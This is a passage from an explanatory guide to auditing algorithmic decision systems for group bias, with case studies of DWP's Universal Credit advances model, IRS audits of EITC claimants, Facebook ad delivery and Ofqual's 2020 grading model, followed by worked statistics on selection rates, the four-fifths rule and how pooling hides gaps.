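| Positive if the label is "fraudulent" | 2% | 2% |

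A model that perfectly predicts incorrect requests refers twice as many people from group B as from group A. Every referral is correct under the merged label, which combines fraud with other incorrect requests. If the label counts only fraud, half of group A's referrals are correct, compared with a quarter of group B's.

Mistaken and dishonest requests for advances are both worth catching, because intent is hard to prove and an advance paid on a mistaken request costs the public as much as one paid on a dishonest request. Stopping a mistaken request before payment also spares the claimant a debt. A single label for both suits a system that checks whether requests are accurate, as long as nobody treats a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

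DWP does separate fraud from error in its national statistics, which it bases on samples of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimates of overpayments for 2025–26: £6.8 billion from suspected fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' honest errors and £1.1 billion from officials' errors. An auditor could have staff sort a sample of declined advances in the same way and then recalculate the results by group.

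Coston's paper offers a statistical test for the sorted sample. The test first adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome separately, so that a more common outcome has no advantage. It then checks whether the scores predict the intended outcome, here fraud, with less error than an outcome they should not predict, here honest mistakes. If the scores do not clearly predict fraud better, the test provides no evidence that the organisation built a fraud model, but this result is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. In Coston's example, a university admissions model passed the test for gender but not for race.

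### What DWP's fairness analyses found

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that DWP redacted the details before releasing it, so readers could not tell which groups fared worse. The next assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives figures for April 2024 to March 2025. In the table, a ratio of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group. A referral counts as correct if staff then declined the advance.

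| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

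The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff agreed with its referrals of the older group much less often. The older group was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to have a request held for checking and then approved. Non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have a request held and then approved, because the model referred them more often and its referrals were correct at about the same rate for both groups.

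DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, and it acknowledged that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals did not meet this standard. The standard is weak, because couples met it even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and was right only about a quarter as often.

These figures show fewer referrals for people who reported an illness, whereas a common criticism, made by the legal charity Public Law Project, is that the system discriminated against people with disabilities. The figures do not settle whether it did, because the claim form asks about disabilities, illnesses and ongoing conditions together, and some of these do not meet the legal definition of disability.

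The department concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It argued that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so some differences between groups should be expected. It also said that the model was about three times as effective as random selection, that a person makes every decision, and that approved requests were typically paid one day later. Staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests and are not told which came from the model, which guards against deferring to a score. But the accuracy figures all count declined requests as fraudulent, and the one-day delay does not include people whose legitimate requests staff declined by mistake.

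In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted assurances, based partly on classified information, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. These assurances do not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, since other features can reveal nationality.

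In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. DWP answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer did not cover the Advances model, which falls outside the category "fraud investigation" because it sends requests to staff who decide on payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias.

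### Broad groups that hide large differences

*Key facts about Asian Americans* (Budiman and Ruiz, Pew Research Center, 2021) reports that 54% of Asian Americans aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2019, compared with 33% of all Americans of that age. The figure was 75% for people of Indian origin, but 18% for people of Laotian origin and 15% for people of Bhutanese origin. Much of this difference reflects how people came to the country, since many Indians arrived on skilled-worker visas and many Laotians and Bhutanese as refugees. An average for "Asian" students therefore describes few of them well, although the difference is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

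Suppose a university admits 44 of 80 Indian American applicants and 4 of 20 Laotian American applicants, which is 48% of its Asian applicants overall. If it admits 40% of everyone else, an auditor who uses the broad category will conclude that Asian applicants do better than others, although the rate for Laotian Americans is only 20%. Pooling different jobs in a hiring audit can similarly hide a gap.

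DWP's comparison of UK and non-UK nationals has the same weakness, because the complaints that reached the citizens' rights watchdog concerned particular nationalities. Currie and Spring recount that in 2022 a member of Parliament described 29 constituents whose benefits DWP had suspended, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria. The team responsible did not use the Advances model, but an average across all non-UK nationals could hide a similar pattern in the model's referrals.

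### Groups defined by more than one characteristic

Single mothers from Bulgaria belong to an *intersection*, a group defined by a combination of characteristics. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which discusses a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in layoffs based on seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired White women before 1964. It also refused to treat Black women as a separate group.

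Comparing outcomes separately by race and by sex can miss even a large gap between groups defined by both. If an employer hires 20 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 White women and 20 of 100 White men, it has hired 30% of women, 30% of men, 30% of Black applicants and 30% of White applicants.

An auditor cannot simply test every combination, because the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability categories make 80 combinations, which leaves an average of 25 people in each if there are 2,000 applicants. The margin of error for a selection rate is roughly:

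margin of error = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people)

For a rate of 40%, the margin of error is 3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 people and 19 points in a group of 25. Testing 80 groups at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about four false alarms even if the system treated everyone alike.

The auditor should choose a few intersections of categories in advance, based on complaints, earlier research or how the system works, and combine several years of data for them. Statistical methods that use data from larger groups give steadier estimates, but they pull a small group's result towards the average and can hide a real gap. For very small groups, reading the individual files is often more useful than calculating a rate.

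The DWP model referred people aged 66 or older at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44. But the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, and its members could claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by transferring from an older benefit. Merging them with people aged 55 to 65 would hide the extreme result, but reporting them separately could make readers too confident in a figure from such a small and unusual group. An auditor should report the results both ways, with the number of people in each group.

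### People whom the form leaves out

Some people do not appear in the comparison. DWP analyses a protected characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it, and it counts "prefer not to say" as no answer. Too few of the people the model referred had answered these questions, so the department could test only age, which it calculated from dates of birth. With only one characteristic to test, it could not examine combinations of characteristics either.

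The rule is sound because people who answer may differ from those who do not. But it also means that weak data collection can prevent a system from being tested. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

Some people have to choose a category that does not fit them. Until 2024, the United States government's standards counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as White, so an audit that followed them would have included a rejected Iranian applicant in the White rejection rate. A form with only two options for sex forces non-binary people to give an inaccurate answer or none. An "other" box lets people avoid a wrong answer, but it combines different groups in the auditor's data.

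Letting people choose several answers or write their own preserves details that an auditor can combine later. The audit should show "other" and "no answer" as separate rows. If people who skipped a question have very different results from those who answered it, comparisons between the named groups may be unreliable.

### Recoding the categories

To find out how much a conclusion depends on the categories, the auditor can change them and run the analysis again.

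1. List every category in the features, the label and the audit. Beside each, write who defined it, when and for what purpose.
2. Before looking at any results, write down at least one plausible alternative. Split a broad group, merge two small ones, move a threshold (as in rules that treat small school classes differently) or let someone else do the classifying.
3. Recode the data and rerun the analysis. A new audit group only requires recalculating the rates, but a new feature or label also requires retraining the model.
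4. Report every version, and state which conclusions changed.

Choosing the alternatives in advance stops the auditor from trying different groupings until the gap disappears, or until one appears.

Some recodings barely change the headline figures but matter to the people blamed for the error. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that DWP sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits that its own records already show. The auditors would call this official error. Overpayments of this kind came to £62 million in 2025–26, so moving them all to official error would reduce claimant error by about 3% and leave total overpayments unchanged.

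Some measurement choices change the whole result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch investigation into how Universal Credit measured monthly income. The system counted wages over a month that began when the person made their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. If the system had used calendar months, it would have counted £1,000 in March and £1,000 in April.

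If changing the categories changes a conclusion, the organisation has to explain why its categories suit the decision, because the test does not show which set is right. A category's original purpose is often a poor guide to whether it suits. For example, a grouping that a statistics office designed for a census may be too broad for deciding who needs extra teaching.

### Whether race and sex belong in an audit

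Some scholars object to treating race and sex as columns in a dataset. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue that race is a product of institutions and relationships between people, and that treating it as a fixed attribute of each person draws attention away from the structures that cause unequal treatment. Many fairness tests estimate what would have happened to the same applicant if only their sex had been different. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it is unclear what such a test should hold constant, because a person's occupation, clothing and career breaks are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society.

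A recruiter who sees a person's name or photograph may assume a different race from the one the person reports. If the suspected cause of a gap between racial groups is a recruiter's prejudice, the auditor should record how the person's race appears to others. If the suspected cause is a history of poor access to schools or hospitals, how people identify themselves will usually be more informative. The auditor should state which measure they used and should not assume that the gap has a biological cause.

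Organisations still need records of race and sex to audit their systems, because unequal treatment continues whether or not these categories have a basis in biology. The kidney formula shows that an organisation can stop using race to score people and still need it to find those the scores have harmed. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains that every transplant programme had to identify the Black patients on its list and check whether they should have qualified sooner. Hospitals that had deleted race from their records could not have done this.

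## Examining what the system is told to optimise

A decision system can serve one group badly even when its label is sound, its data are complete and its categories are sensible. The cause may be the objective function, so the auditor examines this next.

### How an average can sacrifice a minority

Suppose a model has to give everyone in a population the same prediction. Group A makes up 90% of the population and has a true value of 10. Group B makes up the other 10% and has a true value of 20. Developers often train models to minimise the average squared error, which for a prediction of x is:

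average squared error = 0.9 × (x − 10)² + 0.1 × (x − 20)²

This is smallest when x is 11, where it equals 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. The prediction is off by 1 for group A and by 9 for group B, even though every record is correct and each group appears in the data in its true proportion.

A prediction of 15 would be wrong by 5 for both groups, but it would raise the average squared error from 9 to 25, so training does not produce it. Minimising the average absolute error, another standard objective, gives a prediction of 10, which is exactly right for group A and wrong by 10 for group B. A developer may choose between the two objectives out of habit, without noticing that the choice affects how the error is divided between the groups.

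The model's prediction is a compromise only because its inputs don't distinguish the groups. With a feature that did, it could predict 10 for one and 20 for the other. An auditor who finds that errors are concentrated in a small group should therefore look for missing information before asking the developer to give that group more weight. Extra weight moves error from one group to the other, and Blattner and Nelson found that it made no meaningful difference to credit scores.

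### Which unpaid tax to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to working people on low and middle incomes. It automatically selects most of the EITC claimants it audits, without using race as an input. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 to find out whether the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers more often.

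The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of people are Black, or odds of 0.136 to 1. If a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood three times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The method treats the three clues as independent within each race, which is probably not quite true.

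The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer in the example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. This mixes the two groups, so it underestimates the gap. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. This overestimates the gap, because audit rates rose with that probability even among people of the same race. Records of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race supported the conclusion that the true gap lay between the two estimates.

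The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audited EITC claimants more heavily, but this explained only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the ratio was still between 2.9 and 4.4. The IRS also audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

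To find out why, the researchers needed outcomes for people the IRS had no reason to suspect. They used research audits, in which the IRS picks returns at random and checks them almost line by line. They then simulated several ways of choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants, the share the IRS actually audited. Some simulations used a model's predictions, and others used the true results, as if the IRS could know in advance what each audit would find.

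| Claimants ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amount of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted amount of overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True amount of all underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted amount of all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

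The IRS's actual audit rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to those of the model that predicts overclaimed credits. According to public documents, the agency's main program for selecting EITC returns is meant to find such overclaims.

The rows based on true amounts contain no prediction errors, so they isolate the effect of the objective. Even an agency that knew these amounts would audit Black claimants nearly twice as often as others if it looked for overclaimed credits, but less than half as often if it looked for all underreported tax.

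The two objectives lead auditors to different kinds of mistake. Credits depend heavily on children, and the rules about who may claim a child are complicated for unmarried parents. Among EITC claimants, auditors disallowed at least one dependant on 27% of Black taxpayers' returns and 16% of other taxpayers' returns. A credit has a maximum value ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), but there is no limit to how much business income a person can hide. The claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

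Whether the target was all underreported tax or overclaimed credits consistently mattered, but switching from predicting amounts to predicting likelihood had mixed effects. Elzayn and colleagues tested the switch by training models to predict whether an audit would find at least $100. Compared with models that predicted amounts, these models raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was all underreported tax, and lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits.

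The objective explains only part of the gap. Using predictions of overclaimed credits produced a larger disparity than using the actual amounts, partly because the government's records are less complete for some families. The father's name was missing from the birth records of 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 37% of children claimed by others, so the IRS had more trouble confirming that a Black father was entitled to claim his child.

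The broader objective is not neutral either. The model that predicted all underreported tax selected other claimants for audit 3.8 times as often as Black claimants, a larger ratio than the 2.2 that perfect foresight would produce.

The IRS had a practical reason for its choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns, which it mostly checks by post. Changing the objective would raise the total cost nearly tenfold for the same number of audits. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners might have to audit fewer people.

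### What the IRS did next

The IRS (2023) accepted the general findings in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee and promised far fewer audits of tax credits by post. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

The responsible IRS division started 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one of which looks for false business expenses, following the study's finding about more complex returns. However, TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

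The agency's measure of success created another problem. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the audit office of the United States Congress, found that the IRS judged its selection system mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that yield no additional revenue. A low rate is supposed to show that the system finds people who broke the rules. But when a taxpayer does not answer the letters, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. The measure therefore rewards selecting people who do not reply, and the agency's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases. In January 2025, this and five other recommendations were still open.

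CFO Brew reports that new audits of individuals have since fallen, by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and that the IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 to 17,517 by January 2026. Fewer audits mean fewer people with frozen refunds, but they do not change the ratio between groups unless the IRS also changes how it selects people to audit. In a 2026 report, GAO found that the IRS still had no process to ensure that its AI projects contribute to agency-wide goals.

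### An advertisement that reached fewer women

An objective can also produce a disparity through prices set by other people. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that ran in 191 countries. It was set to be shown to men and women alike, but it reached over 20% more men than women.

Facebook probably showed the advertisement to fewer women because they cost more to reach. Advertisers compete in auctions for each person's attention, and they pay more to reach women, particularly younger women. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the gap, because women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it. The researchers also found no sign that the gap reflected women's status in each country.

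Suppose an advertiser's bid wins 60 of every 100 auctions for a man's attention but only 50 of every 100 for a woman's, because shops and cosmetics companies outbid the advertiser more often for women. The system buys the cheapest views, so the advertisement reaches 20% more men than women, even though the advertiser and the platform may have no preference between the sexes.

Lambrecht and Tucker could not inspect Facebook's program, so they inferred this mechanism from prices and the failure of other explanations. Price is unlikely to be the only cause of such gaps. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that an advertisement's content, including its image, could change who saw it even when the budget and target audience stayed the same.

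An advertiser could fix the imbalance by buying separate campaigns for men and women. But in 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers in the United States from targeting job advertisements by sex. The ban prevents advertisers from deliberately excluding men or women, but it also removes the simplest way to correct an accidental imbalance.

### Grades that had to match earlier years

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The government asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years. Teachers tend to predict generous grades, so Ofqual did not simply accept their estimates for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places.

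Schools sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive:

share of a grade = school's past share + r × (share expected from this year's students − share expected from past students)

The expected shares came from the students' earlier exam results, and r was the proportion of students for whom those results were available. The model then assigned the grades in order of rank.

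Suppose 10% of a school's students usually get an A in history. This year's class of 20 did better in earlier exams than previous classes had, so the expected share rises to 15%. If r is 1, the school gets three As. If the teachers believe that five students have earned an A, those ranked fourth and fifth still get a lower grade, however good their work. An outstanding student at a school with a weak record could therefore lose a grade because of earlier students' results.

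This method does not work for very small classes, because the results of a few past students are a poor guide to how the next ones will do. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. The exception was statistically sensible, but private schools have more small classes, so their students kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

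When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were below the teachers' estimates. Most were one grade lower, but 3.5% were lower by two or more. After protests, the government abandoned the model on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the two grades. The share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before.

Ofqual had compared results by sex, ethnicity and deprivation with those of earlier years and found little change. One would expect this from a system built to reproduce earlier results, and the comparison could not show whether individual students had the right grades. Teachers' grades were also flawed, because they favoured students whose schools had been optimistic. But Ofqual's objective prioritised the national total, while students had expected to be judged on their own work.

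### Checking an objective

An auditor can look for similar problems before a system is in use:

1. Write the objective in plain words, including what it leaves out. For the IRS this might be "find the largest overclaimed credits", and for the advertisement "buy the most views for the money". Ask the people responsible for the policy whether this is what they want.
2. Put a price on each kind of error, including its cost to the person concerned.
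3. Choose one or two alternatives that a reasonable manager could defend. Retrain the model with each, keeping the data and the number of people selected the same.
4. Compare who is selected. Report how many people appear on every list, each group's selection rate, and how much of each aim the lists achieve.

The prices in the second step determine the threshold. If the model's probabilities are accurate, acting on a case is worthwhile when its probability is above:

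threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose a benefits office holds suspicious claims for checking. Paying a false claim costs $1,900, and checking an honest one takes $100 of staff time. The office therefore minimises its expected costs by holding claims that are more than 5% likely to be false (100 ÷ (100 + 1,900)). But an honest claimant whose money arrives late may also pay $375 in rent penalties and interest. Including this raises the cost of holding an honest claim to $475 and the threshold to 20%. The office would then pay claims that are between 5% and 20% likely to be false without delay.

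Such prices are partly moral judgements, and a manager can adjust them to justify a decision already made. Publishing them lets others object to a particular figure. If the list of people selected changes little across a plausible range of prices, the exact figures matter less.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Sometimes an organisation can reduce a disparity without changing its aim. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for 20 places. One model selects 14 people from A and six from B, and 15 of the 20 succeed. Another selects 11 from A and nine from B, and 15 of those 20 also succeed. The models are equally accurate at picking successful people, but group B's selection rate is 12% under the first and 18% under the second.

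This can happen because models that use different combinations of features often predict an outcome about equally well. Ordinary training returns one of these models without considering the others. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that developers can therefore no longer defend a disparity merely by pointing to a model's accuracy. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that companies should have a duty to search for a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

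In the tax study, for example, Elzayn and colleagues took the 20 most important features in their model of overclaimed credits and found six that were distributed very differently by race. When they retrained the model without those six, it performed similarly at the IRS's usual audit rate and the disparity was substantially smaller. They caution that their model only approximates the IRS's confidential one, so removing the same six features might not work for the IRS.

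A search can also find a model whose gap looks smaller only by chance. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that each have a true gap of 6 percentage points, and the test measures each gap with an independent error of about 2 points. The model with the smallest measured gap will typically appear to have a gap of only 1 point. In practice, the measurement errors are related when the models are tested on the same people, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. The developer should test the chosen model again on records not used in the search.

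Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, find that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm fails without fresh data, because someone who already knows the outcomes can build a model to fit them. They conclude that courts and companies need a standard of reasonableness for how far to search for such algorithms. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider these limits weak.

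Some critics object that choosing a model for its effect on a racial group is itself a racial decision. Supporters reply that the chosen model still applies the same rule to everyone, and that the developer had to choose between the models somehow. A person whom the first model would have accepted and the second rejects may still feel wronged, with some justification, since the two models are equally accurate. But the choice would also be arbitrary if the developer had used the first model without looking for others.

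Any bias in the label also affects the search, so a model that scores slightly lower for accuracy may actually be better. An auditor should check groups and fairness measures that the search did not consider, since narrowing one gap can widen another.

### Whether to predict at all

Changing an objective assumes that prediction is a suitable basis for the decision. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024) dispute this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper lists seven flaws that undermine those claims:

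- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it does not reveal what would help.
- The label may not match the intended outcome.
- The people the system is used on may differ from those in its training data.
- Some social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
- Differences in performance between groups may have causes that no change to the model can remove.
- People may have no practical way to contest a decision.
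- People may change their behaviour to suit the system, which weakens the prediction.

The researchers applied this list to eight real uses of prediction, in areas such as criminal justice, child welfare and hiring, and found the flaws recurred. They argue that the developer should have to show why a system is legitimate, instead of leaving critics to prove it is not.

The best evidence for the limits of prediction is a competition that Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 teams detailed data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Other data might have allowed better predictions, but few public agencies know as much about a family as these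 teams did.

The main reply is that people have many of the same flaws. A review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that in New York City, a model of defendants' behaviour before trial could have cut crime by up to 25% without more detention, or cut detention by up to 42% without more crime. These results are simulated and depend on estimates for people whom judges had detained. Mullainathan, who worked on both that study and the hospital cost study, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Replacing the hospital model's label removed most of the measured bias, which supports his argument.

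These replies are strongest when an organisation has to ration something and would otherwise rely on hurried staff. They are weaker when it could use a published rule or a lottery, or could remove the need to choose, because evidence that a model beats a judge does not show that it beats these alternatives. The case for refusing to predict is also stronger when a decision punishes people for what they might do than when it offers them help, because a false positive then punishes someone who has done nothing wrong.

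Coston and colleagues take a position between refusing all such systems and repairing them. They observe that a checklist of steps to complete before release is based on the assumption that the release will go ahead, which encourages developers to brush concerns aside. They want the organisation to first discuss whether a model is appropriate for the decision. The IRS faced a version of this question with the EITC. It wrote to the Senate that relying too heavily on audits to fix basic errors can stop people from receiving credits they are entitled to. It planned to help people correct mistakes when they file, which would leave fewer returns for any model to select for audit.

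## Measuring differences between groups

After checking the label, the data, the categories and the objective, an auditor can compare the system's results for different groups. The simplest comparison uses only the system's decisions, so it works even where the recorded outcomes are unreliable.

### Comparing selection rates

1. Choose the decision point. Hiring has several, such as screening, interview and offer. A group that passes each of these three at 85% of the top group's rate ends up with only 61% of its rate of job offers (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so the auditor should compare both the separate stages and the whole process.
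2. Choose the unit, usually one job at one employer over a fixed period. State whether the figures count people or applications, because someone who applies five times appears five times in a count of applications.
3. Calculate each group's selection rate.
4. Divide each rate by that of the most selected group to get the *impact ratio*. If the most selected group is tiny, its rate may be high by luck, so repeat the comparison with the largest group.
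5. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
6. Correct for the number of tests.

American regulators judge the ratio by the *four-fifths rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of *adverse impact*, a substantially lower selection rate for people of one race, sex or ethnic group. A rate below this threshold is a reason to investigate, but the employer may still be able to justify the difference.

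The ratio ignores the number of people involved, so auditors combine it with a two-proportion z-test:

p = people selected in both groups ÷ people in both groups

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. If the system treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

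Suppose an employer selects 80 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The impact ratio is 0.625, the combined selection rate p is 0.65 and z is 4.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the employer selects 8 of 10 and 5 of 10, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.4. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.8 although the ratio is 0.96. A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule by chance, and a large one can have a statistically significant gap that few people would consider important.

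The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a system accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, but the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. Reporting the rates beside the ratio lets readers see this.

Testing many jobs produces false alarms, just as testing many small groups does. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same underlying rate. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 ÷ the number of tests, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ the number of tests, and so on. The last p-value that falls within its limit, and all the smaller ones, count as significant. With five tests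 and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Three results count as significant, compared with four without the correction.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for discrimination at work, plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, a regulatory agenda projected final action on one part of the plan in November 2026, effective January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The calculation is useful to auditors whatever its legal status.

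### How pooling hides a gap

The choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose an employer fills two jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625, for group Y |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4, for group X |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

Selection for each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the groups' selection rates are identical when the two jobs are pooled. Someone from group Y who wanted the first job gains nothing from their group's higher selection rate in the second.

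Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any individual job. For example, both groups might have a selection rate of 60% for job 1 and 20% for job 2. If 80 of 100 people in group X apply for job 1 and the other 20 apply for job 2, while 20 of 100 people in group Y apply for job 1 and the other 80 apply for job 2, the pooled rates are 52% for X and 28% for Y. The auditor might then ask why the groups apply for different jobs, which is a question about recruitment, not the model.

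### Four million job applications

In the largest available study of a hiring system in use, pooling the data hid differences of this kind. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

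Applicants assessed by pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. An average position attracts 2,404 applications, so employers probably reject most of the other applicants without reviewing them.

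| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Share of those positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

In the pooled data, every group comfortably passed the four-fifths rule, as the company's researchers had found earlier. When positions were analysed separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions were unusually popular and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Another measure, adverse impact on Asian applicants, appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact on their group had been recommended at the same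 rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Sorting the positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal the problem. A group's ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana points out that a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. The official example for New York City's mandatory hiring audits appears to pool positions, and even employers, in this way.

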